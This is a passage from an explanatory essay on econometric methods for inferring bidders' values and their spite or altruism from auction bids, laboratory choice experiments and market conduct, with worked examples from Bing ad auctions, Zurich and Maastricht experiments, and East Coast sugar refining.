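| 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The bids are closest to optimal if the item was worth 8 to the bidder, though no value makes them perfectly optimal. If it was worth 6, the bidder paid too much for extra wins, and if it was worth 10, the bidder should have bid high every time.

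In general, let P be the average number of items the bidder won per auction and C the average payment, and let P(b) and C(b) be what these would have been with a fixed bid of b. The bidder's regret is at most r if, for every b,

v × [P(b) − P] − [C(b) − C] ≤ r.

The observer can calculate everything in the brackets from the bids and the rules. When regret is plotted against value, each alternative bid therefore gives a straight line and rules out the points below it. Nekipelov and colleagues call the remaining pairs of value and regret the rationalizable set. In the example, the set's lower edge is a V with its tip at a value of 8 and a regret of 0.25. An observer who assumes a regret of at most 0.5 can conclude that the value is between 7 and 9, but no value fits a regret below 0.25.

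Without the equilibrium assumption, the error in the estimated set still shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of auctions, under mild conditions. This is almost as fast as for a comparable method that assumes equilibrium.

To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues chose the value with the least regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a survey of the field, instead presents the method using the value with the least absolute regret. The survey adds that if the record does not show what other bids would have won and cost, the observer has to estimate this, which works only if the bidders experimented enough and the observer knows how likely they were to try each bid.

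### Advertisers with unknown values

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to a week of auctions for advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertisers' accounts from one industry. Bids in these accounts changed often, sometimes several times an hour, so the advertisers probably used software. Each account had many listings, which are individual advertisements with their own bids. The researchers estimated that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below what a click was worth to them. In each account, about 30% of the listings had almost no regret or negative regret, which is possible because a bidder who changes bids at the right moments can do better than any fixed bid. The other listings had relative regrets spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning.

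These results could not confirm the method, because Microsoft did not know what a click was worth to the advertisers. High regret may mean that an advertiser was learning, but it may also mean that the value of a click changed during the week, and the method assumes that this value is constant. The average estimates were broadly in line with those of older methods, but this is weak support because all the methods assume that advertisers care only about clicks and what they pay for them.

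Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) had the same difficulty in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, which studies estate agents bidding for advertising space on the property website Zillow. They point out that the inferred regret is a lower bound on the true regret, because the method picks the value that gives the bidder the least regret. Even so, about half of the agents who ignored Zillow's recommended bids would have had less regret if they had followed them.

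### 120 bidders with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check the method because they had already run an experiment with assigned values. In each of 24 sessions, five people competed for five advertising positions, for 120 participants in total. Each session ran 1,500 auctions, one per second, and bidders could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the bidder, and the positions had click rates from 2% to 38%. The 45-coin bidder in the best position therefore earned 0.38 × 45 = 17.1 coins per auction before paying for the position.

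Half the sessions used the generalised second-price auction (GSP), in which bidders pay the next-highest bid for each click. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), which charges each bidder for the clicks the others lose because that bidder takes part, so bidding one's true value is always best. Under each rule, half the groups knew their values and half had to work them out from their earnings.

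People changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under VCG when they knew their values. Only 13% of the GSP auctions had bids that satisfied the equilibrium conditions that one standard method assumes. But the bidders did learn. In the second half of the session, their regret was only 10–20% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the version of the auction.

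Nisan and Noti then estimated the values from the second half of each session. These are the root-mean-square errors, as percentages of the true values:

| Payment rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Average bid, assuming truthful bidding | 23.4% |
| VCG | Least regret | 23.4% |
| GSP | Equilibrium with the same prices as VCG | 30.6% |
| GSP | Best response to the bids a player faced | 28.9% |
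| GSP | Least regret | 25.5% |

So the weaker assumption did at least as well, although the only statistically significant difference was between the errors of 25.5% and 30.6%. None of the methods was very accurate, since ignoring the bids and estimating every bidder's value at the average of 33 coins would have given an error of about 31%.

The overall figures also don't show how much bidders differed. Those with the highest value lost less than 6% to regret, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%. Part of this gap comes from measuring regret as a percentage. Suppose everyone bids truthfully under VCG. The 21-coin bidder gets the last position for free and earns 0.42 coins per auction. Moving up one place would turn this into a loss of 0.12 coins. If the 45-coin bidder moved down one place, their profit would fall from 6.30 to 5.76 coins. Both mistakes cost 0.54 coins, which is 9%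 of the top bidder's profit but more than all of the bottom bidder's.

Nisan and Noti found that low-value bidders also had somewhat more regret when it was measured in coins, mainly because they bid too much. Since the values were assigned at random, differences in education or character cannot explain this. Nisan and Noti suggest that people who should have been losing found it frustrating and kept trying to win. The experiment did not test whether some of them also wanted to make the winners pay more.

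This overbidding made the estimates inaccurate. Under VCG, the error was around 40% for the lowest-value bidders and 13% for the highest. Under GSP, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, so a bidder with a value of 21 coins was estimated at 29, more than the next bidder's true value. The method selects the value for which the bids would be most rational, so when people overbid for irrational or emotional reasons, it overestimated how much they valued clicks.

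Jalaly and colleagues argue that such bidders are less of a problem outside the laboratory, where frustrated people can leave. They also blame relative regret, which favours high values. Choosing the value with the least absolute regret instead reduces the errors, and the errors reported above already reflect this.

### Using the whole regret curve

Nisan and Noti tried several corrections. Averaging the two VCG estimates reduced the error slightly, to 21.7%. Adjusting the GSP estimates for each bidder's usual position helped more, but they calculated that adjustment from the true values, so the result shows only what might be possible if researchers understood the bias better.

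*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) made the most useful correction. It averages all candidate values, weighting each by exp(−λ × regret), rather than relying on the single value with the least regret. The weighting resembles logit choice with λ as the precision, but it applies to the regret of a whole series of actions.

One example is a game from an experiment by Selten and Chmura. One player chooses between Up and Down, and the opponent chooses between Left and Right. Up pays x against Left and nothing against Right, while Down pays 9 against Left and 10 against Right. The observer has to estimate x. In one session, the opponents played Left 68% of the time, and the players chose Up only 11% of the time. The equilibrium estimate is x = 13.7, because Up and Down would then be equally good. The least-regret estimate is 13 if x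 must be a whole number.

But the regret rises much faster above 13 than below it. If x were 10, Down would be better, and the players would have lost only 0.33 a round by occasionally choosing Up. If x were 17, Up would be better, and they would have lost 2.08 a round by hardly ever choosing it. Values well below 13 are therefore much more plausible than values well above it. With λ = 3, the weighted average is 10.2, and the true value was 10.

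The improvement held up across 108 sessions of 12 such games, where the typical error in a payoff fell from 3.3 with least regret to 2.3. In the advertising auctions, these were the errors in coins over the whole session:

| Method | VCG | GSP |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium-based | 6.5 | 9.7 and 9.9 |
| Least regret | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Average weighted by regret | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Estimating every bidder's value at 33 coins would have produced an error of 8.5, so under GSP both equilibrium-based methods did worse than ignoring the bids. The weighted average did clearly better than that, and it put 82% of bidders within 6 coins of their true value, which is the gap between one assigned value and the next. Some of the gain probably came from averaging over candidate values from 1 to 60 coins, which pulled uncertain estimates towards 30, close to the true average. The method also did well in the two-player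 games when Nisan and Noti widened the range, although it then needed a higher λ. But when they pooled both players' data in games where the payoffs add up to a constant, least regret had the smaller error.

Later versions have mostly been tested on prediction. Hartline reports that Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) predicted bidders' reactions to changes, such as a shift in supply, better than classical methods did. Better predictions are useful for designing auctions, but this test did not compare the estimated values with true ones.

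### First-price auctions and the thrill of winning

Bajari and Hortaçsu had earlier run a similar check on first-price auctions in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (2003, published in 2005). They used an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin with 18 business students in three groups of six. In each auction, every student received a random value between $0 and $30 and submitted two bids, one in case three people were competing and another in case all six were.

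The standard method assumes that each bidder maximises expected profit and knows how the others bid. It then calculates

v = b + G(b) / [(N − 1) × g(b)],

where N is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is the density of bids around b. If bids are spread evenly from zero upwards, G(b)/g(b) equals b. With three bidders, the estimated value is then 1.5 times the bid, because in equilibrium they would bid two thirds of their value.

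The students bid about 80% of their value instead. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 120% of the true value, so the method produced many estimates between $30 and $40, although no student had been assigned a value in that range. With six bidders, the equilibrium bid is 83% of value and the students bid about 88%, so the estimates were much closer to the true values.

Bajari and Hortaçsu compared this model with four variations on it. The numbers are average distances between the estimated and true distributions of values, with zero meaning a perfect match:

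| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, identical bidders | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Equilibrium, bidders who differ | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Equilibrium, bidders who dislike risk | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Logit choice | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Learning from earlier bids | 0.132 | 0.050 |

Risk aversion performed best, but only after the researchers set its strength to a figure from earlier experiments, because their estimates from the bids were implausible. They preferred the model that let the student bidders differ from one another. But they found its advantage by accident and could not explain why the students would differ, so its success is not strong evidence that it describes how people think.

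The poor result for logit choice matters because so many methods for inferring motives depend on it. With three bidders, it estimated the highest value at $38 instead of $30, and with six, it estimated the lowest at $8 instead of zero. This happened because somebody with a low value has almost no chance of beating five others, so all low bids are worth about the same to them. Logit choice then predicts that they will bid almost at random. Students with low values actually bid close to their value, and nobody bid above it, so their mistakes followed a different pattern from the one logit choice assumes.

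A good match between distributions can also hide large errors about individuals. One student bid so aggressively that the model allowing bidders to differ estimated the student's values at about 1.2 times the true ones. Bajari and Hortaçsu suggest that this student may have felt a "thrill" from winning, but the experiment could not distinguish this from inattention or lack of skill. Without the assigned values, an observer would have concluded that the student wanted the items more than the others did.

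### Adding the rival to the calculation

These experiments support estimates of how much a bidder wants an item, at least when the bidder has a realistic chance of winning. They don't test estimates of how a bidder regards a rival, because every method assumed that bidders cared only about their own winnings.

Collusion would mislead the regret method badly. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10 and take turns to win it with a bid of 1 while the other stays out. Each earns 4.5 per auction on average. Either could have earned 8 per auction by bidding 2 every time if the other had not reacted, so the true regret is 3.5. But if the item were worth between 1 and 3 to each bidder, taking turns would involve no regret at all. The method would estimate a value in that range, and a cartel would look like two people with little interest in the item. Nisan and Noti acknowledge that their approach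 excludes players who sustain such arrangements through threats. Their participants had little opportunity to collude because they could not see each other's bids. Hartline describes how auditors of pricing algorithms use a stricter measure of regret to check for competitive behaviour.

Spite has the opposite effect and passes for a higher value. In the four auctions at the start, if the rival values each item at 10 and our bidder places a weight w on the rival's profit, the least-regret value is

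v = 8 + 4w,

with a regret of 0.25 whatever w is. A self-interested bidder with a value of 8 and a spiteful one with w = −0.5 and a value of 6 therefore explain the bids equally well. The number 4 is the profit that the rival makes by winning at a price of 6.

Assigning the bidder's value would settle which of these two explanations is right. If the experimenters had set it at 6, self-interest would imply a regret of 0.75, and spite would explain the bids better. But a thrill of winning worth 2 coins would also explain them better than self-interest. To distinguish spite from the thrill, the experimenters would have to change the rival's value as well. If they lowered it to 8, the rival would make a profit of only 2, so the effect of spite would shrink to 1 coin, while the thrill would still be worth 2.

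Experimenters could also assign the motive itself by paying a bidder their own profit minus half of the rival's (w = −0.5). They could then hide w and test whether an estimator recovers it from the bids. None of these experiments did this.

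## Experiments that measure spite and altruism in people

The cleanest test of spite is a choice, with no auction, in which a participant gives up something to harm a stranger and gains nothing from it later. For example, a participant can choose 10 points for each of them, written (10, 10), or 9 points for the participant and 5 for the stranger, written (9, 5). The stranger never learns who made the choice, and the two will not meet again. If w is the weight the participant puts on the stranger's points, choosing (9, 5) makes sense only if 9 + 5w is above 10 + 10w, so w must be below −0.2.

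A single choice shows only whether the participant's w is above or below −0.2, so experimenters offer several choices that vary how many points the participant gives up to harm the stranger. The option (8, 5) is better than (10, 10) only if w is below −0.4. Someone who takes (9, 5) but refuses (8, 5) therefore has a w between −0.4 and −0.2, and offering (8.5, 5) would halve that range. Experimenters can measure altruism in the same way by offering choices that help the stranger, since (9, 15) is better than (10, 10) only if w is above 0.2. Including (9, 10) is also useful. It takes a point from the participant and leaves the stranger's points unchanged, so no value of w makes it worth choosing, and the number of people who choose it shows how often participants make mistakes.

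The weight a person puts on another's payoff can also depend on who is ahead. Many people dislike unequal outcomes. In a model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, such a person loses a units of utility for each point by which the other is ahead, and b units for each point of their own lead. When behind, their utility is own payoff − a × (other's payoff − own payoff), which ranks outcomes the same way as a weight of w = −a/(1 + a). When ahead, the equivalent weight is b/(1 − b). With a = ½ and b = ¼, w is −⅓ behind and +⅓ ahead. This person would choose (9, 10) over (10, 15), which looks like spite, but would not choose (9, 5) over (10, 10), because that would create inequality. An observer would report spite if the participant was behind in every choice offered, and altruism if the participant was always ahead.

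Someone who enjoys finishing first might also take (9, 5). The experimenter can test for this by offering a choice between (15, 10) and (14, 5) instead, because the participant is then ahead either way and the threshold is still w = −0.2.

### How spite raises bids

In a second-price auction, the highest losing bid sets the winner's price, so a spiteful bidder has a reason to bid more than the item is worth to them. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) proposes spite as an explanation for the overbidding that experimenters often observe. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own value.

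Start with a rival who bids truthfully. Our bidder has a value of v, bids b, and considers bidding slightly more. With probability 1 − b, the rival has a higher value than b and will have to pay slightly more. But if the rival's value is only just above b, our bidder will now win and lose b − v. The extra harm is worth −w(1 − b) to our bidder and the extra risk costs b − v, so the best bid is where the two are equal:

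b = (v − w)/(1 − w).

With w = −1, this gives (v + 1)/2, as in an example by Morgan and colleagues.

Now suppose the rival is equally spiteful and also overbids. A slightly higher bid raises the price for rivals with values above v, which is worth −w(1 − v). It also wins the item from rivals whose value is about v. Our bidder then makes a loss of b − v, and spares the rival the same loss, which a spiteful bidder would have enjoyed. The total cost is (1 − w)(b − v). How often this happens depends on b′, the rate at which bids rise with value, so in equilibrium

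−w(1 − v) = (1 − w)(b − v)/b′.

A straight line that reaches 1 at v = 1 solves this equation:

b = [(1 − w)v − w]/(1 − 2w).

*Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (Chen and Kempe, 2012) derives a more general version for any number of bidders, each of whom may be spiteful or friendly towards only some of the others.

At w = −0.5 the formula becomes v + (1 − v)/4. A bidder with a value of 0.2 bids 0.40, and one with a value of 0.8 bids 0.85. Low-value bidders overbid most because their rival will probably win and pay the higher price.

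An analyst who assumes self-interest would take the first bidder's value to be 0.40, twice the true value, but would be nearly right about the second. Collecting more bids would not expose the mistake, because the spiteful bids are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, exactly as they would be if self-interested bidders had values in that range.

Even an observer who knows the bidder's value needs to know how the bidder expected the rival to behave. A bid of 0.40 from someone with a value of 0.2 implies w = −0.5 if they expected an equally spiteful rival, but only w = −⅓ if they expected a truthful one. People differ in how much spite they expect from others, and *A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game* tries to measure these differences. It fits a version of Fehr and Schmidt's model to people's decisions about whether to trust a partner who has no financial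 reason to hurt them, and compares those decisions with ones in which a coin replaces the partner.

First-price auctions are even less informative about spite. With two bidders, a self-interested bidder bids half their value, and one with w = −0.5 bids 60% of it. But a self-interested bidder who dislikes risk may also bid 60%, and Morgan and colleagues point out that spite and risk aversion can produce identical bids in these auctions. Spite also doesn't fit particularly well with the results of the first-price experiment that Bajari and Hortaçsu analysed. Chen and Kempe's formula gives w = −1 for the students' bids in groups of three, but only about −0.5 in groups of six.

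### Spite, the thrill of winning or confusion

The low-value players in Nisan and Noti's advertising auctions overbid most, as spite predicts, but there are other explanations. A bidder who values the thrill of winning at 0.1 will add 0.1 to every bid in a second-price auction. Others may misunderstand the auction. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016) describes bidders who know that a higher bid can bring both gains and losses, but overestimate how much it improves their chance of winning or underestimate what they could lose.

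These explanations predict different reactions to changes in the auction:

| Change | Spite | Thrill of winning | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer replaces the rival | Overbidding stops | Continues, perhaps less strongly | Continues |
| The rival is known to have a much higher value | Overbidding grows | No increase | No clear change |
| New rules prevent bidders from harming each other | Overbidding stops | Continues | Depends on how clear the new rules are |

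Cooper and Fang (2008), in *Understanding Overbidding in Second Price Auctions*, gave bidders, or let them buy, rough information about how much their rival valued the item. A self-interested bidder does best to bid truthfully whatever the rival does, so any effect of this information on bids must have another cause. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought their rival's value was similar to their own, which suggests they enjoyed winning a close contest. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought their rival's value was much higher, which is consistent with spite.

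In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2011) told bidders exactly what the item was worth to their rival. The bidder with the lower value overbid more, as spite predicts. Their model also predicts that the bidder with the higher value will retaliate by bidding below that value, which makes overbidding riskier for the rival. A fixed w below zero would never lead anyone to underbid, so such underbidding would point to reciprocity.

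Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, tested the other two changes in the table. Participants bid in pairs over 24 rounds, with a new rival and a new value in each. In an ordinary second-price auction, they bid about 10% more than their value on average. When a computer replaced the rival, the excess fell to about 4%.

Bartling and Netzer also designed an auction in which a bidder cannot reduce a truthful rival's payoff. The winner pays their own bid, and every bidder, win or lose, receives a bonus of b²/2 for a bid of b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a truthful rival, a bidder who values the item at v wins with probability b and then earns v − b. With the bonus, the expected total is vb − b²/2, which is highest at b = v. A truthful rival who wins pays exactly what the item is worth to them, so outbidding them takes away no profit. Average overbidding in this auction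 was indistinguishable from zero against both people and the computer.

More than half of the overbidding in the ordinary auction thus depended on having a person to harm. The thrill of winning explains that part poorly, because it would have raised bids in the new auction too. The 4% overbidding that remained against the computer disappeared under the new rules, so confusion about the second-price rule probably caused it. Still, participants who had spent more money to win a contest with no prize tended to bid higher in all four versions, though the relationship was statistically significant in only two. Some people may therefore enjoy winning enough to overbid, while others underbid for different reasons and offset them in the average.

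If everyone were equally spiteful, overbidding by 6% would correspond to a w of only about −0.07. A few very spiteful bidders among many self-interested ones could produce the same average, so the next step is to measure how spite varies between people.

### When harm is free

Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave 48 students in Maastricht repeated chances to harm others at no cost to themselves. Each student took part in 16 three-bidder auctions. The bidders each submitted a first bid, learned the highest one, and then submitted a final bid no lower than their first. The highest final bid won and the second-highest set the price. Anyone who lost could buy an identical item at a fixed price afterwards, so students often had no reason to try to outbid the leader.

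Suppose a student had bid 40 and the leader 100. A final bid of 99 could raise the price the leader paid without any risk of winning. Kimbrough and Reiss measured spitefulness as the share of this possible increase that the student used, so staying at 40 scored 0 and bidding 99 scored 1. The leader couldn't tell whether a high price was due to strong competition in the first stage or spite in the second, which ruled out deterrence and retaliation as motives.

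The students chose not to compete for the item 383 times, and nearly 70% of those decisions scored exactly 0 or 1. Of the 45 students who had a chance to be spiteful, five did the greatest possible harm every time and six never did any. Neither gender nor the amount of harm at stake made a significant difference.

However, the experiment reveals only the sign of w, not its size, because when harm is free, someone with w = −0.01 should do as much harm as someone with w = −1. We would therefore expect the split between 0 and 1 even if almost everyone's w were close to zero. The students' behaviour also doesn't meet the definition of spite as giving up one's own payoff, since harm was free. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* notes that between 10% and 40% of participants behaved spitefully in earlier experiments, but that those experiments rarely made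 spite costly or offered altruism as an alternative.

Kimbrough and Reiss classified 73% of the students as consistent because their spitefulness showed no significant trend over time. This is a weak test, since the students had fewer than nine relevant decisions each on average, and someone who alternated between 0 and 1 would have passed. Of the twelve students who did show a trend, ten became more spiteful.

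Firms sometimes have similar opportunities. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than a competitor for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us." But the other bidders also compete with Cellcom for phone customers, so they could have profited from weakening it.

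Aradhye and colleagues ask which auctions prevent bidders from harming each other for free. If truthful bidding must be an equilibrium whatever the bidders' values, and truthful bidders must never lose money, the seller's only option is to approach bidders in a fixed order and offer each a fixed price. If the auction must also treat all bidders alike, or never let a lower bid beat a higher one, the seller can never sell the item. Bartling and Netzer avoid this problem by paying bonuses and requiring truthful bidding to be best only on average, but the seller must know how values are distributed to set the bonuses.

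### Three types of people

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018, published in 2019), Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk used costly choices to measure the sign and size of w. In February 2010, 200 students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, and 174 of them returned to make the same choices in May. The researchers excluded 14 who kept reversing their choices as the price of helping or harming rose, which left 160.

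In 39 of the choices, the partner made no move. Some of these put the student behind under both options, some put the student ahead under both, and some let the student choose between being behind and being ahead, so the researchers could estimate a separate weight for each position. The other 78 choices repeated these after a kind or unkind move by the partner. For example, a student could take 450 points and leave the partner with 1,020, or take 210 and leave the partner with 720. A student who picks the second option gives up 240 points to reduce the partner's total by 300, which requires a w below −0.8. In the unkind version, the partner had first turned down a division that gave the student 590 and the partner 880. A student who chose the harmful option only in that version was acting out of reciprocity, not a general wish to harm.

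Bruhin and colleagues assumed logit choice and sorted the students into types without deciding in advance what the types would be. Three types gave the clearest classification. These are the estimates, converted to w, with February first and May second:

| Type | Share of students | w when behind | w when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41%, 36% | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.86, 0.98 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47%, 54% | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.10 |
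| Behindness-averse | 12%, 10% | −0.30, −0.25 | −0.13, −0.05 |

The behindness-averse students were willing to pay to lower the income of people who had more than they did. Bruhin and colleagues put the amount at 78 cents per dollar, but their own utility function gives about 30 cents. When these students were ahead, the weight they placed on the other person's income was not significantly different from zero, and both estimates are too weak for anyone to choose (9, 5) over (10, 10). The experiment therefore found a minority who were spiteful when behind, but no type that was spiteful in general.

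Estimates for all the students together hide this minority. They were w = 0.09 when behind and 0.35 when ahead, and a person with those weights would never pay to harm anyone, although up to a fifth of the students did so in some choices. A model with two types also missed the minority, because both types were altruistic and the model treated the harmful choices as mistakes.

No purely self-interested type appeared, though simulations showed that the method would have found one if it existed. Several other studies classified about half of their participants as purely self-interested. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that many of those people would help others if it cost them little enough, and that the other studies included too few low-cost opportunities to detect this.

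The Zurich researchers' comparison with other samples supports their finding that this kind of spite is uncommon among students. When they translated Kerschbamer's results for 92 Austrian students into their own types, about 5% were behindness-averse. Two studies by Iriberri and Rey-Biel classified 10% and 17% of participants as competitive, which is a similar type. But students are not typical of the population. In a German panel of 3,500 people, about two thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind, a type that did not appear in the Zurich sample.

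The estimates for the three types barely changed between February and May, but some students changed type. 76% had the same type both times. Of the 19 who were behindness-averse in February, only nine still were in May, and eight had become moderate altruists. Nine is still far more than chance would predict, since only a tenth of all students were behindness-averse in May. But someone who used the February results to identify spiteful students would have been wrong about more than half of them in May.

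### From one game to another

Bruhin and colleagues also tested whether the weights predicted behaviour in different games, which the students played in the May session. In ten trust games, a partner could choose 600 points each or let the student decide. A trusted student could keep 1,200 points and leave the partner with nothing, or pay a cost to give the partner 900. The cost ranged from 0 to 900 points. Paying 300, for example, requires a w above ⅓. In two other games, the partner first chose a kind or an unkind division, and the student could then pay 10, 20 or 30 points to raise or lower the partner's payoff by ten times as much.

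The table shows how much of the variation in behaviour the researchers could explain:

| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, cognitive ability and background | 6% | 4% |
| The same, plus predictions from the student's type | 35% | 27% |
| The same, plus the student's own estimated weights | 37% | 30% |

The types clearly carried over to new games. Each student's own weights added little, even though they were based on 117 choices, which suggests that much of the difference between individual estimates was noise. Most records of real conduct contain far fewer choices that are this easy to interpret.

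The predictions failed most clearly where reciprocity mattered. Behindness-averse students were predicted never to pay to reward trust, but at low and medium costs they did so about as often as moderate altruists. They punished more than the others, as predicted, but significantly only after unkind moves, whereas the estimates implied that they would also punish after kind ones. Both altruistic types also punished unkind moves, although their estimated weights implied that they never would.

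An observer who saw only the responses to unkind moves would therefore find spite in all three types, and one who saw only the trust games would find altruism. Estimating one fixed w from all the games doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a player has w = −0.5 towards people who have treated them badly and w = 0 towards everyone else. If half of the record follows bad treatment, a single estimate will be around −0.25, which understates the player's spite towards people who have treated them badly and overstates it towards everyone else. Levine's formula allows for this difference by making the weight depend on what the player thinks of the opponent, but the observer then has to work out what the player thought.

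Bruhin and colleagues suggest that reciprocity depends on how obvious the other person's kindness or hostility is. Trusting somebody with 1,200 points is plainly kind, but many moves in the original menu were harder to judge. Bruhin and colleagues recommend measuring how kind or hostile people think an action is and including this in the model. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, review evidence that merit and luck also matter, so the weight people place on another person's payoff may depend on how that person came to have it.

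Even the options a person turns down can change the apparent weight. Bruhin and colleagues cite an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller in which one player proposed how to divide 20 points and the other could reject the proposal. When proposers chose between (10, 10) and (17, 3), 71% chose the equal division. When they chose between (9, 11) and (17, 3), only 33% chose (9, 11). If a fixed w had determined these choices, the percentages should have been the same, because both generous options require w to be above 1. Fear of rejection may explain part of the difference, since (17, 3) looks greedier next to an equal split. But the results also fit people who like equality and don't particularly want to give the other player more than they keep.

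## Market records and the question whether firms compete

Firms leave long records of prices and sales but rarely reveal what each unit costs to make. An economist studying a market therefore lacks the knowledge of payoffs that every laboratory experimenter has. One common approach is to assume that each firm maximises its own profit plus w times its rivals' profits, and to estimate w and the costs together.

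### One price, three explanations

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of P = 80 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each sells 20 units, so the price is 40. If a firm sells one more unit, it earns P − c, where c is the cost of making it, but the price falls by 1. The firm loses 1 on each of its own q units. Its rival loses just as much, and the firm gives that loss a weight of w. Neither firm wants to change its output when

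P − c = (1 + w)q.

With a price of 40 and an output of 20, this becomes 40 − c = 20(1 + w), which has two unknowns. All of these explanations fit:

| Cost per unit | w | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Full collusion |
| 20 | 0 | Competition between self-interested firms |
| 30 | −0.5 | Mutual spite |

Economists often report a conduct parameter θ instead of w. It is 0 when the price equals the cost of the last unit (the marginal cost) and 1 when the firms price like a monopoly. With N firms,

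θ = [1 + (N − 1)w]/N,

so the three explanations above correspond to θ = 1, ½ and ¼. If the cost were 40, θ would be 0 and w would be −1. Economists call this perfect competition, not extreme spite, and they have a good reason. Self-interested firms that compete by undercutting each other's prices, instead of by choosing how much to produce, may also end up selling at cost. A negative w is therefore evidence of spite only if the observer knows how the firms compete.

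### Separating costs from motives

The most direct solution is to find out the cost. If the firms' accounts show that a unit costs 20, then w = 0.

Another is to wait for demand to change in a suitable way. Suppose buyers become less sensitive to price, so that demand is now P = 120 − 2Q. The firms could still sell 40 units at a price of 40, but each extra unit now lowers the price by 2. The demand curve has rotated around the observed point, and the explanations no longer agree:

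| w | Cost per unit | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| −0.5 | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| −1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The more the firms care about keeping the price up, the more they take advantage of buyers who have become less sensitive to it.

An increase in demand that leaves the slope unchanged is less informative, because costs may depend on output. A spiteful firm with w = −0.5 and a marginal cost of 20 + 0.5q chooses the same output as a self-interested firm with a constant marginal cost of 20, however high demand is. In 1982, Bresnahan proposed solving this problem by using rotations of the demand curve. Perloff and Shen later argued that this approach fails even in the simple linear case, but *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2023) found an error in their proof. *Revisiting the Identification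 of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) shows that conduct can be identified if and only if something rotates the demand curve.

A merger can also help, because it gives two former rivals a reason to treat each other's profit as their own, and the observer can then see whether the remaining firms react as self-interested competitors would.

### Sugar refiners with known costs

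Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, checked the method on sugar refining on the US East Coast between 1890 and 1914, an industry whose costs they could work out. Refiners needed 107.5 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, and the price of raw sugar was public. From testimony to official inquiries and a government audit, they estimated the other costs at about 26 cents per 100 pounds. On average, the price was only about 5% above marginal cost. Multiplying this margin by the price elasticity of demand, slightly above 2, gives a θ of about 0.10.

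Genesove and Mullin then estimated θ as if they did not know the costs. Demand became less sensitive to price every summer, when people bought sugar to can fruit. They estimated that a monopolist would have charged about $1.05 more per 100 pounds in the canning season. The actual increase, after allowing for the price of raw sugar, was 8 cents, which implies a θ of 0.04.

Genesove and Mullin consider the estimate close enough to the direct measure to support the method. Both figures are far from monopoly, although the estimate is less than half of the direct measure and could not rule out perfect competition. The method was less good at estimating costs, putting those other than raw sugar at between 39 and 47 cents instead of 26. Assuming the wrong conduct gave much worse results. When they assumed full collusion, the estimates implied that refiners made a pound of refined sugar from about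 half a pound of raw sugar, which is physically impossible.

The sugar refiners also show that a negative w can easily mislead. The industry averaged six firms, so self-interested firms choosing their outputs would have had a θ of about 0.17. The direct measure of 0.10 converts to w = −0.08, and the estimate of 0.04 to w = −0.15. Genesove and Mullin argue that the refiners kept prices down because high prices would have attracted new refineries or foreign sugar.

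The price wars look even more like spite. In 1898 two new firms opened large refineries, and the dominant American Sugar Refining Company and its rivals cut prices so far that the average price in 1899 was below marginal cost. The estimates detected the change in conduct during the price wars, and its size was close to what the cost records implied. (According to an earlier version of the study, *Validating the Conjectural Variation Method*, the method did this better only when the researchers assumed that costs had stayed the same.)

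However, Genesove and Mullin conclude in *Predation and its rate of return* (2006) that the price wars were predatory, meaning that the dominant firm accepted losses for later gains. The clearest effect of the price wars was to let the firm buy new entrants and small competitors more cheaply, and they may also have discouraged others from building refineries. The firm waged them only when they were relatively cheap. Even correctly measured losses therefore do not establish spite if the record ends before the gains arrive.

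### Beer prices after a joint venture

In June 2008, the second- and third-largest brewers in the United States, Miller and Coors, combined their American operations. That autumn the new company, MillerCoors, raised its prices, and so did its largest competitor, Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI), which brews Bud Light. The prices of the imported beers Corona and Heineken showed no lasting increase.

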